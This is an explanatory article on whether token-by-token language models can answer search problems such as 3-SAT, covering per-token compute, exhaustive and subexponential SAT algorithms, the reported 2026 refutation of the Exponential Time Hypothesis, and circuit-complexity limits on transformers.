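# Can language models that predict one token at a time answer questions that seem to need an exponential search?

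## The question and the argument that such models must fail

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and people now ask them to work out timetables, seating plans, delivery routes and logic puzzles. Such a problem can have an enormous number of possible answers, called candidates, of which perhaps only one is right. The set of all candidates is the search space.

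The model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If the search space holds 10^30 candidates, it seems that no such model could check them all, and that any correct answer must come from luck or memory. Researchers have published versions of this argument since at least 2021. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how a model produces a token and how computer scientists measure the difficulty of a search.

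### How a model produces a token

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they choose each token using probabilities that depend on the text so far. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Any probability distribution over texts factors this way, so the formula alone does not restrict the model. The restriction comes from using a single network, with the same parameters, to compute the factors for every position in every text. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Separate parameters for each position would require too much data and storage, as Baptista and colleagues explain.

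Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and produces a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A simple procedure picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text.

The most common design for such networks is the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes its steps. The network first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions in the text to each vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

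Depth is the number of layers, which must run one after another because each layer needs the results of the one below. Width is the amount of computation done in parallel within a layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta measure width by multiplying the length of the vectors, the number of parallel attention computations, and the number of bits in each number. They treat depth as a constant, so the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input.

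As a rule of thumb, a network with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) lists what this rule leaves out. Attention requires additional operations, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a formula in which their number per token grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text. Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The rule then gives 98 billion operations per token, compared with 3.2 trillion if all the parameters were counted.

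The rule has no term for difficulty. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that any 17-token prompt required exactly 109,243,372,873 of them, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or posed a small algebra problem. That is about 6.4 billion per token, or roughly two for each of the model's three billion or so parameters.

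### A problem with many candidates

The standard example of a search problem is 3-SAT. An instance consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

A clause with three different variables fails in exactly one case, when all three of its parts are false. "A or B or C" fails only if A, B and C are all false. With three variables there are eight assignments, and seven suitable clauses can rule out seven of them:

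| Clause | The one assignment it rules out |
|---|---|
| A or B or C | A false, B false, C false |
| A or B or not C | A false, B false, C true |
| A or not B or C | A false, B true, C false |
| A or not B or not C | A false, B true, C true |
| not A or B or C | A true, B false, C false |
| not A or B or not C | A true, B false, C true |
| not A or not B or C | A true, B true, C false |

Only "all true" remains, so the answer is yes. An eighth clause, "not A or not B or not C", would rule out that assignment too, making the answer no.

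Checking every candidate in turn is called exhaustive search. Anyone can check eight candidates by hand, but each new variable doubles the number, because every existing assignment can be combined with either value of the new variable. Ten variables allow 1,024 assignments, 20 allow about a million, and 100 allow about 10^30. A computer that tested a billion assignments per second would need about 40 trillion years to test every assignment of 100 variables.

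### How fast the work grows

Computer scientists describe how the computation a method needs grows with the size n of the problem, which here is the number of variables. Growth is polynomial if the computation stays within a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it grows like 2 raised to a power proportional to n. Subexponential growth is between the two, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as the square root of n.

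| n | n³ (polynomial) | 2^√n (subexponential) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 400 | 64 million | about 1 million | about 10^120 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | about 10^30 | about 10^3010 |

In this table, the subexponential method takes less computation than the polynomial one at 100 variables but far more at 10,000. "Subexponential" and "polynomial" describe how computation grows as problems get larger, so the terms alone can't be used to predict how long any single problem takes. The seven-clause example is easy for every method.

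P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT belongs to NP because an algorithm can check an assignment, such as "all true", by reading through the clauses and confirming that each contains something true. This check can only confirm a yes-answer. When no assignment works, as with the eighth clause above, no single assignment can show that.

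3-SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, though 3-SAT has had a subexponential one since October 2026, when Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the problem does not need exponential time. Whether P equals NP remains open.

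### The argument in four steps

In these terms, the argument against language models has three premises and a conclusion, which later steps of reasoning can use as a premise. Each can be tested separately.

1. The question has exponentially many candidates. For 3-SAT this is plain counting. What needs testing is how much follows from it: does a vast number of candidates force a long search?
2. Answering the question means examining a number of candidates that grows exponentially. The test here is what the best algorithms do, and whether a trained network can guess well enough to skip most of the search.
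3. The model does a bounded amount of work per token. How much can a network of fixed depth compute in one forward pass, and does the bound move if the network computes for longer without writing anything?
4. So the model can succeed only with exponentially many parameters or exponentially many tokens. Two calculations test this: how large a network would have to be to answer in a single token, and how many written steps a search takes.

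Suppose, generously, that testing a candidate takes only one operation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs 98 billion operations per token, enough to test every assignment of 36 variables but not of 37. An exhaustive search over 100 variables would take about 10^19 tokens. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as of late 2025, could together produce at most 20 billion tokens per second from a model with a trillion parameters. At that speed the search would take about twenty years, and each additional variable would double the time. A network would need roughly 6 × 10^29 active parameters to finish the 100-variable search within a single token.

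Sikka and Sikka published the bluntest version of the argument. They estimate that a transformer's work on N tokens is about N² times the length of its vectors, regardless of the task. They reason that if a task needs more steps than that, the transformer can get it right only by accident. For support they cite the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which proves that a machine can solve some problems with more computing time that it cannot solve with less. Showing that a particular question is one of these problems takes a separate argument, which the claim about examining candidates is meant to provide.

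Two of Sikka and Sikka's examples show what that claim involves. In one, the model must list every string of a given length over some set of tokens. The list is exponentially long, so any person or machine would need exponential time just to write it down. 3-SAT differs because its answer can be one word. The other example, checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, is closer to 3-SAT. Sikka and Sikka put the number of routes to compare at about 10^17, assuming the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. Under that assumption, the checker does have to compare every route.

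They also doubt that it helps models to reason in writing before they answer. They argue that each reasoning token comes from the same bounded operation, and that a model is allowed far fewer tokens than many tasks require. They offer this as intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later work.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) makes an earlier and more careful version of this argument. It starts from the same observation, that the usual architectures do only a bounded or linear amount of work per symbol. It allows the model's parameters to differ for each length of text, to come from unlimited data and training, and to grow polynomially in number with the length. Even so, there are kinds of text for which no such model can compute the next-token probabilities correctly, because doing so would amount to solving an NP-complete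 problem.

Unlike the four-step argument, this result rests on an explicit assumption about complexity classes, which most specialists accept but nobody has proved. Its conclusion is also weaker, because Lin and colleagues show only that the number of parameters must grow faster than any polynomial, and that growth could still be much slower than exponential.

Neither version deals with training. A network might be large enough for some setting of its parameters to carry out a search, but training might never find that setting. To carry out the search, a model needs both expressivity, which means that such a setting exists, and learnability, which means that training can find it.

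### Three different demands

People who ask whether a language model "can solve" 3-SAT may mean any of three things, and the argument applies more strongly to some than to others.

The strictest demand is to answer at once. Given the seven clauses, the first token the model writes must already be "yes", so it has to work out the answer in one forward pass. A looser demand is to answer after reasoning. The model may first write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, perhaps trying A as false, noting that no values of B and C then work, and going on to A as true. Each token of that text adds another forward pass. The third option is to answer with a program or a solver. The model translates the clauses into code, other software does the search, and the model reports the result. The limit on the model's computation per token then applies to the translation but not to the search.

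*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tested all three approaches on the same 77 problems, including graph colouring, seating and timetabling. The model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, gave a correct result on 74.0% of the problems when it answered directly and 98.7% when it reasoned first. When it translated the problems for a solver, it got 84.4% right, or 89.6% when the system returned conflicting constraints for repair. When answering directly, the model also invented solutions to 3 of the 14 problems that had none. The problems were fairly small, the largest having 60 to 120 decision variables, so the high score for written reasoning is weak evidence of how well it would work on larger ones.

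On harder problems, models can do better with tools than without them. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 329 combinatorial problems, keeping only those that at least one leading model got wrong. They then gave models from spring 2026 access to Python and to solvers for problems like SAT, for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9% without tools to 80.9% with them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet ran without extended thinking, so its 18.5% is closer to a measure of how well it answers immediately than of how well it could do by reasoning.

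Handing work to a solver often raises accuracy, as *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) also observes, but it no longer tests whether the model can do the whole task itself. The model can also mistranslate the problem for the solver. In Sarkar's experiment, the first translations were right for every problem in six of the seven domains but wrong for every problem in duty scheduling, where the model had to express rules about total staffing. The solver searched those faulty versions without error, but it was answering a different question from the one in the prompt.

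## Why a vast number of candidates need not mean a long search

Route planning is a counterexample to the argument's second premise, that a question with exponentially many candidates takes an exponentially long search. Suppose a driver has to cross a grid of 20 by 20 city blocks from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, always heading east or south. There are 137,846,528,820 possible routes. To find the fastest, a program goes through the crossings in order and records the shortest travel time to each one. The driver can reach a crossing only from the north or the west, so the program takes the times it has already recorded for those two neighbouring crossings, adds the travel time of the connecting street to each, and keeps the smaller sum. It reaches the far corner after 400 comparisons.

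The program never examines most of the routes. Once it has found the fastest way to a crossing, it can drop every slower way there, along with all the routes that begin that way.

### True-or-false equations

A second example is closer to 3-SAT because it has the same candidates, all the ways of making n variables true or false. Each condition fixes whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even.

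1. An odd number of A, B and C are true.
2. An even number of B, C and D are true.
3. An odd number of A, C and D are true.
4. An odd number of A, B and D are true.

Four variables allow 16 assignments, but nobody has to test them, because adding the counts of any two conditions gives a new condition. A variable that occurs in both contributes either zero or two to the total, so it doesn't affect whether the total is odd or even, and it drops out of the new condition.

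- Conditions 1 and 3 share A and C. Odd plus odd is even, so an even number of B and D are true.
- Conditions 1 and 4 share A and B, so an even number of C and D are true.
- Condition 2 and the new condition on B and D share both B and D. Only C remains, with an even count, so C is false.
- C and D have an even count, so D is false. B and D have an even count, so B is false too. Condition 1 then makes A true.

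With 100 variables and 100 conditions, there are about 10^30 possible assignments, but a program can find one that works in fewer than a million elementary operations. It uses one condition to remove a variable from all the others, then repeats this for the next variable. Each removal takes at most 99 combinations of two conditions, and each combination involves at most 101 entries. The program can also tell when no assignment works, because some combination then leaves the impossible condition that zero is odd.

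### Clauses of two variables and of three

2-SAT is the version of 3-SAT in which each clause joins only two variables. It has as many assignments, and here too a program can combine conditions. "A or B" and "not A or C" together give "B or C", because B must be true if A is false, and C must be true if A is true. The new clause also has two variables. With 100 variables there are only 20,000 clauses of one or two variables, so a program can derive every clause that follows from the original ones and check whether they contradict each other.

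With three variables per clause, the same step makes clauses longer. "A or B or C" and "not A or D or E" give "B or C or D or E", and combining that with others can give even longer clauses. There are about 5 × 10^47 possible clauses of any length over 100 variables, so deriving everything that follows is no longer practical.

*Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) describes another method for 2-SAT, which Christos Papadimitriou published in 1991. The program starts from a random assignment. As long as some clause fails, it picks a failing clause and flips one of its two variables at random. Any satisfying assignment makes at least one part of that clause true, so at least one of the two variables must differ from its value in that assignment. The flip therefore has at least a one-half chance of correcting a wrong value.

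The number of wrong values lies between 0 and n, however many assignments there are. A random walk with even odds covers a distance of n in roughly n² steps. If a problem with 100 variables has a satisfying assignment, a million flips find one with a probability above two thirds. Ten separate runs bring the chance of missing it below one in 50,000.

In 3-SAT, a failing clause may have just one wrong value among its three variables. A random flip then corrects that value with probability 1/3 and makes a correct one wrong with probability 2/3, so the walk tends to drift away from the solution. Uwe Schöning showed in 1999 that if the program restarts from a new random assignment after every 3n flips, it needs about (4/3)^n attempts, which is exponential but far fewer than 2^n.

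### The best known algorithms for 3-SAT

The current record comes from PPSZ, a method named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, who introduced it in 1998. The program goes through the variables in random order. If a few clauses already force a variable's value, it sets that value, and otherwise it flips a coin. It repeats this until it finds a satisfying assignment or has tried often enough to conclude that there is none. By August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best analysis of this method gave about 1.307032^n steps, and each improvement since 2005 had changed only the fourth decimal place or beyond. A base of 1.307 amounts to guessing about 39 coin flips correctly for every 100 variables.

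PPSZ and Schöning's walk have a tiny chance of missing a solution. *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) gives a record of 1.328^n steps for algorithms that don't use randomness. Monien and Speckenmeyer's branching algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618^n steps.

| Method | Steps for n variables | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^n | about 10^30 |
| Branching (1985) | 1.618^n | 8 × 10^20 |
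| Random walk with restarts (1999) | 1.334^n | 3 × 10^12 |
| Best method without randomness (2018) | 1.328^n | 2 × 10^12 |
| Improved PPSZ (2026) | 1.307^n | 4 × 10^11 |

These figures leave out polynomial factors, which would raise all of them. At a billion steps per second, the shorter search takes seven minutes instead of 40 trillion years. An exhaustive search would take DeepSeek-V4-Pro 10^19 tokens by the earlier, generous count. By the same count, the shorter search's 4 × 10^11 steps match the operations behind fewer than five tokens, though a network may not be able to arrange its operations into such a search. The growth is still exponential, so 200 variables would take about 2 × 10^23 steps, or nearly six million years at the same speed.

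Sikka and Sikka's example of finding the shortest route through 20 cities, a case of the travelling-salesman problem, shows a similar gap. There are about 10^17 routes, but a checker that stores partial results needs only about 400 million steps to prove which one is shortest. For each set of cities and each last city, it records only the shortest way to visit that set and end there.

No one knows whether 3-SAT requires a long search. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, but no one has proved that none exists. Such a proof would settle the P versus NP question, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as still open. Similarly, no one has published a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, or proved that there can't be one. So premise 2 fails as a general rule, and for 3-SAT it rests on many people having tried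 and failed to find a faster algorithm.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The bases in the table fall from 2 to 1.307, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that they can't keep falling towards 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, is that the best possible base approaches 2 as the number of variables per clause grows, so that exhaustive search becomes almost unbeatable.

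In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The O stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. Without the fraction, the exponent would be proportional to n, as in exhaustive search. The fraction log log n / √log n eventually shrinks towards zero, so the base falls below any fixed number above 1 once n is large enough. The algorithms also do more than ETH concerned: Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.

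Many other results depended on ETH or SETH. Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One is finding k points that are all linked to one another in a network of n points. The obvious method tries about n^k groups, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better. Fortnow points out that such a conclusion may still be true but now needs another justification.

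The refutation does lead to faster algorithms for some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard problems about choosing points in a network, among those that become solvable in subexponential time. The paper reports no such speedup for several problems in which the chosen points must be connected. Translating connectedness into clauses takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving. Fortnow gives a similar reason why the refutation doesn't speed up the travelling-salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes roughly 2^n steps.

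Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that most of the old theory needs only small repairs. They return to a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. Under the 3-SAT form of this conjecture, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms don't violate this, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold under the older conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents.

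### How the new algorithms avoid testing assignments

Several researchers have published simpler proofs since October. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of these, an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, as simpler than the originals. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) is the easiest introduction for readers without the mathematical background, because it explains one of OpenAI's two methods with an example small enough to check by hand.

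With three variables A, B and C, five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both "A or B" and "B or C". A program can count them by scoring each clause 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, multiplying the two scores, and adding up the products over all eight assignments. If the clauses had no variable in common, the program could count the satisfying assignments for each clause separately and multiply the results, but these clauses share B.

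The trick is to change the second clause gradually until it no longer shares B with the first. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the score of "B or C" is 1 − (1 − B)(1 − C). In this clause only, the blend (1 − T)·B + T·C replaces B, where T is a number that the program can choose. The total over all eight assignments is then 5 − 2T.

- At T = 0 the blend is just B, so the total is the count the program wants.
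- At T = 1 the blend is C, and the second clause becomes "C or C". The clauses now share nothing. "A or B" has three satisfying assignments and "C or C" has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
- The total changes along a straight line with slope −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore raises it from 3 to 5.

The program gets the right count from an easier version of the problem. With more clauses, the line becomes a curve, but the curve is still a polynomial, so a limited number of values and slopes determine it.

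A large formula is harder to split into separate groups of variables, because at any one value of T many clauses still connect different groups. The method summarizes each group briefly, for example by how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination of summary values. Once those values are fixed, it can count each group on its own. The slopes take extra work because the groups separate only at the chosen value of T, not at nearby values.

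Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer values of T need more slopes. OpenAI's proof balances these increases so that each group is a fraction of all the variables that shrinks as their number grows, which makes the total work subexponential. OpenAI's sharpest bound comes from a different method, described in an appendix, that combines tables of numbers along a network.

### The size at which the new algorithms help

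The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's settings to work out when its algorithms start to do something new. The appendix's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The method with the blended variables is an exhaustive search up to about 2^(10^10) variables.

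Even past those sizes, the proof doesn't immediately guarantee a gain. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the appendix for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that the proven running time stays above 2^n until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

Anthropic's algorithm doesn't help at practical sizes either. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) compared its proven bound with those of the best earlier algorithms. He estimates that, even after several improvements of his own, it beats them on general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved, under a simplified model of its cost, that no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can beat them below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone would not make this approach usable.

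The best proven guarantee for every formula that anyone could store is still about 1.307^n. But premise 2 is now false for 3-SAT in the strict sense, because subexponential work is enough. Someone arguing against language models can therefore no longer use ETH to claim that a model would need exponentially many tokens. A claim about formulas of 100 or 1,000 variables has to rest on something else, such as the methods known to work at that size.

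### Worst cases and typical cases

All the bounds so far are for the hardest formula of a given size. Many formulas are much easier. For example, if a formula's 100 variables split into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, a program can search each group separately and test about 2 × 10^15 assignments instead of 10^30. More and smaller groups would reduce the work further.

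Random formulas with the same number of variables can vary greatly in difficulty. Each clause of three different variables rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n · (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. For 100 variables and 200 clauses, the average is about 3 × 10^18, and a program can usually find a satisfying assignment quickly. With 800 clauses there is almost certainly no satisfying assignment, and contradictions tend to appear after the program has set a few variables.

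The hard formulas are in between. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque reported in 1992 that backtracking, which fixes one variable at a time and undoes the latest choice after a contradiction, took longest at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Around the same ratio, which later estimates put near 4.27, random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. At 427 clauses for 100 variables, the average number of satisfying assignments is still about 220,000, but many formulas have none and a few have a great many. A program often has to fix many variables before it reaches a contradiction that shows an earlier choice was wrong.

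Formulas near this ratio are a standard test for software, and Dias and Lima used a public collection of them with 20 to 250 variables. For formulas with 50 variables, one textbook counting method would need tables of at least 2^34 entries, but specialised counting programs routinely handle formulas of that size.

Engineers who check circuits or software produce a different kind of formula, often with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. They usually solve these formulas with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver sets one variable, works out which other values that forces, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause from it, adds the clause to the formula, and goes back to the choice that caused the contradiction.

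Suppose a formula contains "not A or not D or E" and "not A or not D or not E", and the solver has made A and D true. The first clause then requires E to be true and the second requires it to be false. The solver learns "not A or not D". If the formula has 100 variables, this clause rules out a quarter of all assignments, about 3 × 10^29, without the solver having tested any complete assignment.

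Vassilevska Williams and Williams note that solvers of this general type have been the fastest in practice since the early 2000s, but still take exponential time on some practical formulas. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat CDCL on practical problems.

Difficulty depends on the method as well as the formula. The odd-and-even conditions from earlier can be written as clauses, four for each condition on three variables. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that for some families of such formulas, every refutation that works by combining clauses is exponentially long. Plain CDCL works this way, so it needs exponential time on them. Elimination solves the same problems in about n³ steps because it treats each condition as a single equation instead of several separate clauses.

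## What a network can compute for a single token

DeepSeek-V4-Pro does most of its 98 billion operations per token in parallel, but its layers have to run one after another. So if a model must answer in the next token, premise 3, which bounds its work per token, mainly limits how many steps it can run in sequence. Complexity theorists use circuits to study such limits.

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes ones and zeros as input and outputs a one or a zero. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with fixed depth and polynomial size, using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs a one if at least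 k of its inputs are ones. It can take any number of inputs, so it can count in a single step.

### From a transformer to a circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that the length of each number in bits grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the general method as building a small circuit for each part of a layer and joining these circuits together. A simple version, for vectors of fixed length, goes as follows.

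1. Small calculations become tables. If a calculation reads c · log₂ n bits, those bits have only n^c possible settings. A circuit can store the result for each setting, using AND gates to recognise the setting and OR gates to read out the result. This takes a few layers of gates, and the size is polynomial.
2. The feed-forward step reads one vector, which is a fixed number of short numbers. A table can do this, with one copy for each position in the text.
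3. Attention compares pairs of positions. The comparison reads two vectors and yields a weight, so a table can do this too, with about n² copies side by side.
4. Attention then adds up to n vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This sum reads too many bits for a table, and here the circuit needs threshold gates. It can write each number as a row of ones, so that 2, 3 and 1 become 11, 111 and 1. The gate for "at least six ones" then outputs a one and the gate for "at least seven" a zero, so the sum is 6. Short numbers give rows of polynomial length.
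5. Dividing the sum by the total of the weights involves only two short numbers at a time, so the circuit can use a table again.

Each layer of the transformer becomes a fixed number of gate layers. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If each transformer layer became 15 gate layers, a 60-layer network would become a circuit of depth 900, whether the text had a hundred tokens or a million.

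The TC0 limit allows a lot of computation, including sorting a list, multiplying or dividing long numbers, and checking a proposed assignment for 3-SAT. For the 3-SAT check, one layer of OR gates can test all the clauses at once, and a single AND gate can combine the results.

### How much depends on precision

A text of a million tokens needs 20 bits to number its positions, so precision that grows like log n is a reasonable match for the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers common in practice. Other assumptions give different limits. With unlimited precision, a single number could store an entire text, and the argument with tables would fail. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely regard unlimited precision as unrealistic.

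If the number of bits of precision stays fixed as the text grows, the limit drops to AC0, which is TC0 without the threshold gates. AC0 circuits can't decide whether most of their input bits are ones for inputs of every length. The limit drops because of rounding. Attention spread evenly over a million tokens gives each a weight of one millionth, which may round to zero.

*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very small number format in which 4 + 5 rounds to 8 because the format has no 9. In any fixed format, adding more copies of the same number eventually stops changing the sum. The paper shows that its transformers, which have no information about token positions, can therefore recognise texts with exactly five a's but not texts with more a's than b's.

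The limit also depends on the type of attention. The TC0 result covers the commonly used softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. If each attention computation could use only one position, the limit would again be AC0, even with very precise numbers.

### Long chains of dependent steps

Suppose someone lines up five numbered cups and carries out a list of n shuffles, each rearranging all five. To find the final order, a person would update the arrangement after every shuffle, and each update depends on the previous one. A light switch is easier to follow because whether it ends up on depends only on the number of flips, which threshold gates can count.

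David Barrington proved in 1989 that the cup problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve every problem in NC1. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a maze is also at least as hard as everything in NC1, according to *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026).

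Some of the easy problems from the previous section also seem impossible to solve in one pass. In 2-SAT, the clause "not A or B" means that A implies B, so a formula can be represented as a set of one-way links. It has no solution exactly when the links lead from some variable to its negation and back. 2-SAT and the problem of whether one-way links connect two points are both complete for NL, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n if it is allowed to guess. Most researchers believe that NL is larger than TC0. If so, no network of fixed depth can solve 2-SAT in one pass at every length, even though an ordinary program can solve it without a long search.

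No one has proved most of the separations behind these conclusions.

| Task | What it takes to show that one pass can't do it at every length |
|---|---|
| Following shuffles of five cups, or paths in a maze | TC0 ≠ NC1 (unproved) |
| Following one-way links, or 2-SAT | TC0 ≠ NL (unproved) |
| 3-SAT | TC0 ≠ NP (unproved) |
| Formulas with "for every value" and "for some value" | Nothing unproved |

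Each assumption in the table is weaker than the one above it, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would establish all of them. It is still conceivable that fixed-depth counting circuits can solve 3-SAT.

The formulas in the last row resemble two-player games in which one player needs a reply to every move the other makes. A transformer uses the same parameters for texts of every length, so a simple rule can generate its circuits, and a program can evaluate those circuits with memory proportional to log n. A theorem from 1965, the memory counterpart of the time-hierarchy theorem that Sikka and Sikka cite, implies that this is too little memory to evaluate the formulas.

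### What the proofs of 2026 changed

In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. AI systems have since settled many questions in complexity theory, but none of the results that specialists have discussed separates TC0 from the larger classes in the table. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still treated TC0 ≠ NC1 as a conjecture in October.

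One of OpenAI's October results, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), is that random choices add nothing to what programs with logarithmic memory can do. This shows that some classes above TC0 are equal, but it doesn't separate any of them from TC0. OpenAI also broke a four-decade-old barrier for depth-three circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives further bounds of this kind, but they concern AC0, which has no threshold gates.

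Lower bounds for circuits with threshold gates are much weaker. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, March 2026) proves a lower bound above n² gates for depth two, where the best earlier bounds had not improved for a decade. A separation would need a bound above every power of n, at every fixed depth.

The closest thing to a breakthrough came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't imply the corresponding separation for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% in response.

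### What more layers buy

A network may not need one layer per step, even when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a text lists many people and says who each one passes a parcel to. Ana passes it to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and so on through Dan, Eve, Finn, Gita and Hana to Ivo. The task is to find who has Ana's parcel after eight handovers.

Following the parcel takes eight lookups in a row, but a network can work on all the entries at once. In each layer, it looks up the person currently named in each entry and replaces that name with the one in that person's entry.

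| | Ana's entry names | Handovers covered |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Ben | 1 |
| After 1 layer | Cleo | 2 |
| After 2 layers | Eve | 4 |
| After 3 layers | Ivo | 8 |

In the second layer, for example, Ana's entry names Cleo, and Cleo's entry already names Eve. Each layer doubles the distance, so L layers cover 2^L handovers. If each doubling took four layers, a 60-layer network could still cover 32,768 handovers.

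The same method works for the cups, because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. Ten rounds of merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs reduce a list of 1,000 to one.

If the paths branch, the network has to keep an entry for every pair of points. In each round, it marks a pair as connected if some third point already connects to both. For 1,000 points, ten rounds are enough, so the method needs little depth, but it needs a great deal of width because each round involves a million pairs and a billion combinations of three points.

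Merrill and Sabharwal formalized this idea in 2025 by proving that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to log n can follow the cups, or any other process with a fixed number of states, at every length. These transformers can also decide whether two points in a graph of n points are connected, if the input includes about n³ blank positions to provide the width. Each doubling of the input's length requires only a fixed number of extra layers.

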